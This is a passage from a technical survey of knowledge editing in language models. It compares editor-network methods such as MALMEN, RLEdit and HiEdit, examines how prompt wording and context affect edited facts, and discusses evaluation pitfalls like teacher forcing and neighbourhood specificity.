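MALMEN, from Tan and colleagues, keeps MEND's editor architecture but combines its outputs differently. For each token $j$, the editor proposes a weight change $S_j$, which would shift the layer's output for the input $u_j$ by $d_j = S_j u_j$. MEND adds all the proposals together, so the actual shift is

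$$\Big(\sum_i S_i\Big) u_j = d_j + \sum_{i \neq j} S_i u_j$$

The last term is interference from the other proposals. MALMEN instead looks for one change $S$ that gives every input approximately its intended shift. With the inputs as columns of a matrix $U$ and the intended shifts as columns of $D$, it minimizes

$$\|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda \|S\|^2$$

The solution is

$$S^* = D U^\top (U U^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

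Suppose a layer with a single output receives two edits, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The first should raise the output by 1, and the second should lower it by 1. The proposed weight changes are (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6).

| Way of combining | Combined change | Shift for edit 1 | Shift for edit 2 | Shift for an unrelated input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
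| Least squares, λ = 0 | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Least squares, λ = 0.1 | (0.67, −2) | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 |

The sum loses 80% of each intended shift. Least squares recovers the full shift, but its weight change is five times as large and moves the unrelated input five times as far. The term with $\lambda$ limits this growth, and MALMEN learns the value of $\lambda$ during training. The term also makes the problem solvable when there are too few inputs to determine $S$. In a test with 512 edits on GPT-2, every score was zero without the term.

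In the same test, replacing the sum with least squares raised reliability from 52.2% to 99.7% and generalization from 50.7% to 96.1%, while specificity fell slightly from 17.0% to 16.5%. MALMEN also splits its computation to save memory, which allowed it to apply 16,384 edits to GPT-J at once. This took 12.25 hours including training, compared with 33.75 for MEMIT. With 8,192 edits, reliability was 99.7% and generalization was 92.8%.

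MALMEN resolves interference within a batch, but its editor still trains only on the original model. If new corrections arrive a month later, the editor has to apply them to a model that the first batch has changed.

### RLEdit trains on whole sequences

Li and colleagues address drift by training the editor on sequences of edits. Their method, RLEdit, describes the process in the terms of reinforcement learning:

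- The state consists of the model's current weights and the next fact to edit.
- The action is the weight change $\Delta_t$ that the editor produces.
- The reward is high when the new fact works, recent edits still work and unrelated answers stay the same.

In full, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = -\sum_{i=t-k}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i}\big(L_{e,i} + \lambda L_{loc,i}\big) - \eta \|\Delta_t\|^2$$

As in MEND, $L_e$ measures failure on a reworded prompt and $L_{loc}$ measures changes in the answer to an unrelated prompt. RLEdit always compares answers to unrelated prompts with those of the original model, so small changes that build up over a sequence of edits still lower the reward. The last term penalizes large weight changes.

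The sum covers the current edit and the ten before it. With $\mu = 0.95$, the previous edit counts 95% as much as the current one, and the tenth edit back counts 60% as much. Suppose an edit about Big Ben follows the one about the Louvre and lowers the probability of "Rome" for the Louvre from 80% to 40%. The loss $L_e$ for the Louvre rises from 0.22 to 0.92, which, after weighting by 0.95, reduces the reward by 0.66.

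RLEdit runs through a whole training sequence and adds up the rewards before adjusting the editor. The editor is therefore trained on models that its own earlier edits have changed. Because RLEdit backpropagates the summed losses, its procedure is closer to MEND's training than its name suggests.

### The main test: 400 batches of 20

Li and colleagues applied 8,000 edits from zsRE in 400 batches of 20 and measured the scores after the last batch. The table shows reliability, generalization and specificity, in that order. The scores without edits come from later tests in *HiEdit* and by Ma and colleagues, which used different samples.

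| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.6 / 35.9 / 38.6 | 32.8 / 31.9 / 39.5 | 44.5 / 43.6 / 48.1 |
| MEND | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 / 9.0 / 2.1 | 46.6 / 42.5 / 19.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 / 11.1 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 44.3 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 / 81.5 / 29.1 | 81.2 / 73.2 / 30.3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 / 87.3 / 44.8 | 84.4 / 79.8 / 37.2 | 71.1 / 67.4 / 27.4 |

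RLEdit had the best scores on all three models. It took 0.22 seconds per edit including training, compared with 6.2 for AlphaEdit. Its specificity was close to or above the unedited level on Llama and Gemma, but about 20 points below it on Mistral.

The retrained version of MALMEN was trained again on the edited model after every three batches. The gains were small, which suggests that outdated training was not the only problem. Retraining still did not teach the editor to preserve earlier edits, and it may have started from a model that was already too damaged to repair.

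In the same test on FEVER, a dataset of claims to be labeled true or false, RLEdit's reliability was between 89.0% and 95.4%. On Gemma, ordinary MALMEN almost matched it, with 94.6% reliability and 68.7% specificity, so drift does not ruin every editor on every task. However, FEVER has only two labels, so a model that always gives the same one would score about 50%.

The number of separate weight changes, as well as the number of facts, seems to matter. When *HiEdit* tested RLEdit with 8,000 zsRE edits applied one at a time, reliability on Gemma was 69.1%, compared with 84.4% in batches of 20. Li and colleagues also found that training often failed to converge when edits were very frequent.

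### Adding sequence training to MEND and MALMEN

In a shorter test with 20 batches of 100 edits, Li and colleagues added RLEdit's training to the two older editors, which raised average scores by 22.89% for MEND and 51.86% for MALMEN. These are probably percentage points, since some of the original scores were close to zero. The averages combine results on CounterFact and zsRE and give specificity half the weight of the other two measures.

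The team also removed parts of RLEdit in the same setting. Without sequence training, reliability on zsRE with Llama fell from 88.7% to 0.6%. Removing the penalty for harming earlier edits lowered reliability by only one point and generalization by two, on average across three models and three datasets. Training on already edited models therefore explains most of the gain, though the penalty might matter more over longer sequences.

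RLEdit's advantage did not extend to CounterFact. After 2,000 edits to Llama, RLEdit scored 62.4% on generalization and 52.4% on specificity, while AlphaEdit scored 94.2% and 67.9%.

### HiEdit chooses the layers for each edit

RLEdit changes the same set of weight matrices for every fact. *HiEdit*, from April 2026, adds a small network that picks half of them for each edit (six of twelve on Llama with zsRE).

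1. The selecting network receives the input and error signal of every candidate matrix.
2. It gives each matrix a score and keeps those with the highest scores.
3. An editor of the MEND or MALMEN type computes changes for these matrices only.
4. The selecting network's reward is the editor's reward with the chosen matrices minus its reward with all of them.

A selection therefore receives a positive reward only if it works better than changing everything. The main test applied 8,000 edits one at a time. "Early edits kept" averages reliability and generalization on facts edited at the start of the sequence.

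| Model and dataset | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity | Early edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zsRE | No edit | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| | RLEdit | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 70.7 |
| | HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, zsRE | No edit | 32.8 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
| | RLEdit | 69.1 | 65.9 | 25.2 | 57.7 |
| | HiEdit | 82.1 | 78.4 | 32.4 | 68.7 |
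| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | No edit | 7.2 | 9.1 | 89.8 | 8.7 |
| | RLEdit | 66.4 | 55.3 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| | HiEdit | 66.5 | 55.7 | 45.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CounterFact | No edit | 8.2 | 10.8 | 88.7 | 10.4 |
| | RLEdit | 55.5 | 49.9 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| | HiEdit | 64.1 | 52.8 | 43.6 | 54.0 |

The paper reports an average gain of 8.48% over RLEdit. Much of it comes from Gemma, and on Llama with CounterFact the two methods are almost equal.

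HiEdit largely fails to stop edits from affecting similar facts. Before editing, both models preferred the correct object on almost nine in ten CounterFact neighbourhood prompts. After 8,000 edits with HiEdit, they did so on fewer than half, and HiEdit did slightly worse than RLEdit on Gemma.

Part of HiEdit's gain on zsRE comes from changing fewer matrices. With a MEND-type editor on Llama, RLEdit's specificity was 27.0%. Choosing half the matrices at random in both training and editing raised it to 33.6%, and HiEdit's learned choice raised it to 41.8%. HiEdit's choices also varied by topic, often including layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases. However, this comparison used only 32 facts, and layer 13 was among its choices for over 88% of a larger sample.

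### Expected tokens and free answers

The zsRE scores measure the share of the expected answer's tokens that the model ranks highest, apparently with teacher forcing. By this measure, unedited Llama already scores 36.6% on the edits. CounterFact's usual score is looser because it doesn't require the new object to be the model's top choice. When *HiEdit* added that requirement, its method's reliability on Llama fell from 66.5% to 31.7% and its generalization from 55.7% to 22.4%. Specificity under this rule was 10.8%, about half the unedited model's 21.7%.

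The paper also includes some longer answers from edited Llama models. One early edit set Bethlehem Steel as the builder of the USS Leedstown. After 2,000 edits with RLEdit, the model named General Motors, and after 10,000 it named the British shipbuilder Swan Hunter. The model edited with HiEdit still named Bethlehem Steel after 20,000 edits, though after 2,000 it had repeated the name over and over.

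Some answers began correctly and then broke down. When asked about a recently edited insect family, the model edited with RLEdit gave the right name, Gryllidae, but continued with invented words and numbers. A score based only on the expected tokens could count this answer as correct. These are selected examples, and none of the main tests measured how often such failures occur.

### Larger tests and a method without an editor

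The sequential tests of RLEdit and HiEdit cover models of 6 to 9 billion parameters and mostly stop at 20,000 edits. The editors also need many training edits, which someone with only a few unusual corrections would not have. RLEdit uses at least half of each dataset for training, so its test questions closely resemble its training questions.

Ma and colleagues independently compared editors on 20,000 zsRE edits, applied in batches of 100. MEND and MALMEN scored below 4% on reliability with all three models in the table.

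| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 91.1 / 89.6 / 41.4 | 71.6 / 67.6 / 30.7 | 72.7 / 68.5 / 21.8 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 / 87.4 / 49.5 | 85.3 / 80.8 / 47.4 | 78.0 / 72.4 / 27.1 |

RLEdit still performs well after many edits, but UltraEdit had higher specificity on every model without training an editor. RLEdit collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed its running normalization, but normalization can't be the whole explanation for its success, because MALMEN uses it too and still fails. Ma and colleagues also tested UltraEdit on up to 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, where its reliability was between 66% and 72%, but they didn't include any editor networks in that test.

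## Why a weight edit can depend on how the question is asked

An edit can fail even when no later edit disturbs it. A model edited to answer "Rome" after "The Louvre is in the city of" may still answer "Paris" when the question follows a paragraph about the museum or refers to the Louvre as "it". An edited model is prompt-sensitive if its answer about the edited fact changes with the wording of the question, the text before the question or the format of the answer. Weight edits seldom erase the old fact, so many of them, like in-context edits, have to compete with it.

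### Telling prompt sensitivity from other failures

Over-editing is a different error, in which the model gives the new answer to a question about something else. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that after an edit of the form "X is Y", models tended to complete both "X is" and "X is not" with Y. Although the two prompts differ by only one word, this is over-editing because the negated sentence needs a different answer.

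Unedited models are also inconsistent. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked the unedited chat version of Llama 2 7B for facts from CounterFact. It gave the original answer to 31.8% of the plain prompts, and to 57.0% when the prompt also contained an instruction and examples.

To separate this ordinary inconsistency from the effect of an edit, researchers need to give the unedited model the same prompts and count how often it stops giving its original answer. Suppose an added paragraph lowers an edited model's rate of "Rome" from 95% to 60%, and the unedited model's rate of "Paris" from 90% to 80%. About 10 points of the 35-point drop are ordinary inconsistency, and the edit accounts for the other 25. Adding a paragraph on an unrelated topic is a useful second control because it shows whether the drop depends on the paragraph's content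 or only on the extra text.

### How the words around the subject affect an edit

ROME and MEMIT tie a new fact to a key, which they take from the activations at the last token of the subject's name. Words that change this key also change the size of the edit's effect, by the dot-product rule. Each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the key for "Louvre" is the same in "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Louvre can be found in", but different in "Where would I go to see the Louvre?"

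Both methods try to allow for this by averaging the key over several short texts $x_j$ placed before the edit prompt $p$:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + p)$$

ROME averages the subject's key over 20 preceding texts, which start with common words such as "The" or "Because" and, at five or ten tokens each, are unlike a long conversation about the subject. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) examined how keys in Llama 2 move when the prompt comes with 512 tokens of unrelated text, uses another name for the subject, or reorders the subject's tokens. It concludes that a model's own activations can't serve as keys that are both robust and specific. The subject's position also matters. In the GPT-J edits that *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) linked to a breakdown of the whole model, the key without any preceding text differed sharply from the averaged one.

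Even if the key matches, later layers can bring back the old answer. Suppose the edit gives "Rome" a score 2 points above "Paris". If these are the only likely answers, "Rome" has a probability of 88%. A preceding sentence about the Eiffel Tower that adds 3 points to "Paris" lowers this to 27%, even though the edit's own effect is unchanged. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) show a real case in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, where an edit changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. When a question about the iPhone came first, the model paid most attention to "iPhone", and "Apple" gradually became the most likely answer in the later layers.

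A question can also leave out the subject's name. If the question calls the Louvre "it", the edited layer receives the right key only where the name appeared earlier in the text, and attention has to carry the new fact from there to the answer.

### Edited models in conversation

Ma and colleagues tested edits in realistic dialogue. They used MEMIT to insert false facts into Llama 2 7B and chose 50 that were inserted successfully. GPT-4 then played a user who chatted with the edited model for up to five turns, asking about related facts without revealing the new answer. Human annotators read the transcripts.

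In 38% of the dialogues, the model gave the new answer and then returned to the original one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without returning to the original. After one edit named Richard Dawkins as the author of the novel *Misery*, the model correctly recalled that Dawkins is a biologist and then contradicted itself about who wrote the book.

The annotators also found obvious fabrications in 78% of the dialogues, including a claim that the United Kingdom borders China. It is hard to know how many of these came from editing, because small chat models make up facts even without it. The paper includes the *Misery* conversation with the unedited model, which consistently named the right author, but one dialogue is not enough to serve as a control. GPT-4 also had instructions to look for confusion, so ordinary users would probably cause less of it.

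A second experiment tested edits to 2,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time. The model answered in its own words, and an edit counted as successful if the new answer appeared in its first sentence.

| Prompt | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact request | 55.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| CounterFact's own rewording | 9.6 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Longer sentence with a blank to fill in | 2.5 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
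| Exact request after a passage about the subject | 13.7 | 55.7 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
| Same passage, pronoun instead of the name | 10.7 | 21.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| User doubts the new answer | 9.8 | 16.9 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

The passages came from Wikipedia, and the team removed the old answer from them. Adding a second passage about an unrelated subject in front lowered ROME's score only from 55.7% to 51.7%, so length alone does not seem to be the main problem.

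Pronouns did much more damage to ROME and MEMIT, as expected, since their edits are tied to the subject's name. In a smaller test on 1,000 facts, FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trained one later layer, succeeded on 90.6% of prompts after a passage and on 85.7% with a pronoun. These scores don't show whether FT-M also changed other facts. SERAC, by contrast, failed on blanks because its classifier didn't recognise the question as related to the edit, so the unedited model answered it.

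The doubting prompts are a less direct test of an edit. In one, the user rejects the new answer and demands another. In the other, the user supplies the old answer, and the prompt includes a line in which the model seems to agree and apologise. A model that follows this conversation will give the old answer, however well the edit worked. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses both prompts to test robustness.

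When an edit fails, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. On zsRE, adding a simulated dialogue before the question lowered ROME's success rate from 95.9% to 15.1%, but the old answer appeared in only 0.8% of cases. In most of the failures, the model gave neither the new answer nor the old one.

Standard benchmarks may also make edits look more robust than they are, because many of their subjects are obscure. Wikipedia pages about subjects in CounterFact and zsRE often get hundreds of views a month, compared with tens of thousands for subjects in ordinary question-answering datasets. For the most-viewed subjects, success on the exact request hardly changed, but success on rewordings was about 14 points below average with ROME and 11 points with MEMIT.

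Ma and colleagues tried several remedies on ROME:

- Adding realistic passages and dialogues to the texts used for averaging the key raised success after a passage from 55.6% to 71.8%.
- Having the edited model first replace the pronoun with the subject's name raised success on pronoun questions from 21.0% to 36.8%.
- Having a separate language model first work out which fact the question was about raised the same score to 67.0%, and success on doubting prompts from 16.9% to 51.3%.

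When the edited model had to work out the relevant fact itself, success on doubting prompts reached 75.5%, but success on blanks fell from 67.0% to 41.7%.

### One related sentence before the question

Park and colleagues studied preceding text more systematically with a benchmark called CHED, which adds a sentence of up to 20 words before each of 21,782 CounterFact prompts. The sentence mentions the subject, the old or new object, or something that Wikidata links directly to one of them. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, it might mention Magic Johnson or the basketball federation FIBA. They chose uncommon linked names because very common ones hardly affected the results.

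Its success criterion is strict. The model writes up to 50 tokens, which must contain the new object and must not contain the old one. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits, including CoRE, the team's own method:

| Sentence before the prompt mentions | No edit | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence added | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| The subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| The old object | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
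| The new object | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Something linked to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Something linked to the old object | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Something linked to the new object | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |

The unedited model gave the new object 40.1% of the time when the sentence before the prompt mentioned it, so high scores in the row for the new object reflect copying as well as editing. The low scores in the row for the old object are also hard to interpret. An answer that says Jordan plays soccer but once played basketball would count as a failure, and a sentence about basketball before the prompt makes such an answer more likely.

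The sentences that only mention something linked to the old object are a fairer test, and they lowered MEMIT's success rate by 18 points. The linked name alone lowered it by about as much, to 73.2%.

In a separate test with shorter answers, Park and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when sentences appeared in a user's chat message than when the same sentences came directly before the prompt. They also tried random sentences as a control.

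| Sentence before the prompt, MEMIT | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the old object | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Random | 92.4 | 87.4 |

Switching to the chat format caused a 5-point drop with random sentences and a 12.6-point drop with related ones. Most of the larger drop therefore depends on what the user's message contains. The team suggests that chat training makes models attend more to users' words.

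CoRE changes two steps of MEMIT. When it searches for the new value, it puts combinations of the subject, old object and new object before the prompt, in place of texts that start with common words. It also adds a penalty that keeps the model's internal states similar whichever text comes first:

$$L_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

Here $h_i^\ell$ is the state in layer $\ell$ after the $i$-th text, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of each state vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For sentences linked to the old object, the new texts alone raised success from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. Specificity was nearly the same with CoRE (34.8%) as with MEMIT (34.7%), compared with 48.1% before editing.

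Newer locate-then-edit methods also perform better on these sentences. *SUIT* (2025) reports that MEMIT averaged 74.5% on CHED's six kinds of sentence, AlphaEdit 91.0%, and the paper's own method 93.7%.

### Facts learned from a passage

CHED adds text that was absent during the edit. The reverse problem arises when a model learns a fact from the middle of a passage and later must recall it without the preceding text. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context reliance.

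In one study, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were trained on whole passages from the AKEW benchmark by ordinary next-token prediction, then asked about facts from different places in each passage. The models recalled facts less well the later they appeared. Scores for overlap in wording with the correct answer were up to 56% lower for facts after the sixth than for the first.

To test the cause, the team put the original preceding text back in front of the question, after checking that it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely. The models had therefore stored the later facts but could not retrieve them from the question alone. Some of the recovery may come from clues in the restored text, which an unedited model could also use.

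Zhou and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer, that a single training step can cause context reliance. For example, suppose a passage states that the Louvre has relocated to Rome. While learning to predict "Rome", the model attends equally to "Louvre" and "relocated", whose vectors $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Its input is then $0.5p + 0.5q$, and training ties "Rome" to that mixture with a strength of 3. "Louvre" alone already supports "Paris" with a strength of 2.

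| Words in the prompt | Input | Score for "Rome" | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Louvre" and "relocated" | $0.5p + 0.5q$ | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| "Louvre" only | $p$ | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

When the prompt contains both "Louvre" and "relocated", "Rome" gets the highest score. Without "relocated", all the attention goes to "Louvre", which doubles the support for "Paris" but leaves the score for "Rome" unchanged.

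Two remedies did not work. Splitting the passage into sentences slightly improved recall of later facts but harmed recall of early ones, probably because words like "he" and "it" lost their meaning. Training on paraphrased passages lowered scores everywhere.

The team's own remedy, COIN, adds two terms to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{cons}}$$

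$L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model's prediction from all the preceding text agrees with its prediction from only the last few tokens, so the model has to learn each fact in a form that works without the distant context. $L_{\text{cons}}$ penalises weight changes that would affect the edited layer's output for general text.

With fine-tuning alone, the wording score fell by 41.8% from the first facts to the last, and COIN reduced this fall to 22.9%. The remaining decline may come from the fixed number of recent tokens, since some facts need more context than others.

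The form of the question still mattered with COIN. This table gives the wording scores for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Unfinished sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.6 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.8 | 42.8 |
| COIN | 60.2 | 47.0 |

COIN gained about 43 points over the unedited model on unfinished sentences, but only 10 on questions about the same passages. The unfinished sentences resemble the training text more closely.

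### More varied answers after a single edit

A model can give the new answer once and something else on the next try. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this variation before and after single edits. For each fact they wrote six paraphrases, sampled five answers to each, and turned all 30 answers into vectors that represent their meaning. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty:

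- Aleatoric uncertainty is variation between answers to exactly the same prompt. The team measures it as the average distance of the answers from their mean.
- Epistemic uncertainty is variation between paraphrases. The team measures it as the average distance between the paraphrases' mean answers.

One of the edits changed the model's location for the Leaning Tower of Pisa from Italy to France. A line with "France" at 0 and "Italy" at 1 can show how the answers to two wordings of the question might differ.

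| Answers after the edit | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wordings give "France" half the time and "Italy" half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One wording always gives "France", the other always "Italy" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total is the average of the two. Only the second row shows prompt sensitivity, because the wording makes no difference in the first. In practice the two are harder to separate, because with five samples per paraphrase the mean answers also differ by chance.

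The study reports the relative growth in total uncertainty:

$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

This compares each edited model with its unedited version, a control that many robustness tests lack. Uncertainty rose in every combination of model, editing method and dataset, by 12% to 87%. On Llama 3 8B with zsRE, it rose by 44% with ROME, 42% with MEMIT, 31% with AlphaEdit and 38% with MEND.

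Gu and colleagues see the growth in uncertainty as a sign that weight changes interfere with what the model already knows. But IKE, which doesn't change the weights, raised uncertainty by 40% in the same test, so much of the growth may come from giving a model a new answer that conflicts with its old one. The main results also don't split the growth into its two kinds, so they can't show how much of it is due to wording.

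Some of the paraphrases are far from ordinary questions, such as one that asks for the "sonic architect" behind an album instead of the artist. In a small check with 20 main questions, human judges rated the models' answers lower after editing. ROME had the largest increase in uncertainty and the largest drop in ratings on the edited questions, while AlphaEdit had the smallest of both. However, three methods are too few to establish a link between uncertainty and ratings.

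### The test format is part of the prompt

Many editing tests use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how it works. The test joins the question to the correct answer, runs the model once on the combined text, and reads its prediction at each position of the answer. When the model predicts the second token, it has already received the correct first token, even if it would have written a different one.

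Suppose an edit is meant to make a model place the Louvre in New York, and the answer consists of the tokens "New" and "York". After the question, the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "New" 30%. Once "New" is added to the input, the model gives "York" 99%.

- If the model answers freely and always picks the likeliest token, it writes "Paris", and the edit fails.
- A teacher-forced test that counts matching tokens gives the edit half marks, because "York" is correct.
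- A teacher-forced test that compares the average probability per token (the geometric mean) passes the edit. "New York" scores $\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.99} \approx 0.54$, which beats 0.50 for "Paris".

If every token of the answer is the model's top choice under teacher forcing, the model will write the same answer on its own. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores only when part of the answer is wrong.

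In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much test conditions matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. The usual editing tests gave success rates of about 96%, but the average was 38.5% when Llama 2 7B had to answer freely under realistic conditions. Average reliability on zsRE also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8% across three models, so the QAEdit questions were not the main cause of the drop.

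The realistic test differs from the usual one in four ways. Yang and colleagues examined each on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model writes its own answer, cut at the correct length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
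| GPT-4o mini judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

ROME's score fell by about 8 points when teacher forcing was removed, and by another 23 when the model was left to generate until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over, and another correctly gave April 1st but added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Unedited models can also keep writing past an answer, so part of the 23-point drop may not come from editing.

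The effects also depend on each other. Without task instructions, letting the model end its own answer cut ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%. The instructions made edits less reliable at first, but they helped the model stop.

The gap between the two kinds of test also appears with newer models and long sequences of edits. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) applied edits from a corrected version of the MQuAKE dataset to Llama 3.1 8B one by one, then tested all of them after the last edit.

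| Method | Exact request, teacher forcing | Exact request, free answer | Rewording, teacher forcing | Rewording, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 47.9 | 19.3 | 43.3 | 14.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 51.4 |
| GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 80.0 |

GLIME, the paper's own method, trains on each new fact along with a few earlier edits and pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated requests. The pairs are meant to preserve the model's normal way of writing. GLIME's score fell much less than AlphaEdit's when the edited models had to answer the exact requests freely. On reworded requests, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher with free answers than with teacher forcing, so teacher forcing does not always give the higher score.

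## When an edit changes answers about other facts

An edit that works under every wording can still do harm, because the weights it changes also help to answer other questions. After an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the harm can take three forms:

- The new answer spreads to other subjects. The model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome as well.
- The new answer spreads to other questions about the same subject. The model completes "The Louvre first opened in the year" with "Rome".
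- The model's probabilities shift without changing its top answer. It still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but "Vatican" has become a more likely continuation than before.

CounterFact's neighbourhood score detects only whether an edit spreads to other subjects. Its prompts never mention the Louvre, and it compares only the probabilities of the old and new objects.

### The Louvre and Obama

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium (355 million weights) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model continued with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". The top score was much higher than before the edit, so ROME had done more than replace one city with another. The team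 calls such over-strong associations "loud facts".

CounterFact+ measures this problem by placing the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. In CounterFact+, a sentence stating this new fact comes before an incomplete sentence about the native language of the philosopher Montesquieu, which the model has to complete. The right answer is still "French", and the score is again the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than "English". The test is fairly realistic, because a text that mentions an edited fact will often go on to mention similar ones.

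The team also introduced a measure that covers every possible next token $w$, called neighbourhood KL divergence:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

$P$ is the unedited model's probability and $P^*$ the edited model's, both for the same prompt. Suppose these are the probabilities after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit | Contribution to NKL |
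|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rome | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Lyon | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Vatican | 10% | 30% | −0.11 |

"Paris" leads "Rome" by 40 points both before and after the edit, so the neighbourhood score and the average lead stay the same. The divergence is 0.22, which shows that the edit affected the model's output for this prompt, but not whether the change is harmful.

These are the results for single edits to GPT-J, where FT-L is constrained fine-tuning of a single layer:

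| Method | Specificity, CounterFact | Specificity, CounterFact+ | NKL, CounterFact | NKL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| FT-L | 79 | 54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

The divergences are in millionths. They are probably averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary rather than sums, so their ratios matter more than their size. On the ordinary prompts, MEMIT had the best specificity of the three methods. When the edited statement was placed before the prompt, FT-L did best, though it also fails most often on rewordings.

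### How much of the loss comes from the added sentence

The unedited model's specificity also fell, from 83% to 63%. It had no edit that could affect other answers, so the added sentence alone caused the 20-point drop. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, and the added sentence ends with the wrong answer.

Comparing each edited model with the unedited one on the same prompts separates the two effects.

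| Method | Points lost to the edit, ordinary prompt | Points lost to the edit, sentence added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| ROME | 4 | 30 | 26 |
| MEMIT | 1 | 23 | 22 |

ROME's fall from 79% to 33% therefore consists of a 20-point drop that the sentence causes in any model and a 26-point drop that it causes only in combination with the edit. The divergence needs no such correction because it already compares the two models on identical prompts. It rose about fivefold with ROME and elevenfold with MEMIT, but only by 60% with FT-L.

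The subtraction is only approximate because it assumes that the sentence affects edited and unedited models equally. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" contradicts what the unedited model has stored but agrees with what the edited model has stored. The baseline also depends on how the prompt presents the statement. When Zheng and colleagues labelled it "New Fact:" in their fact-only test, the unedited GPT-J's specificity was 37.9%, far below the 63% measured here.

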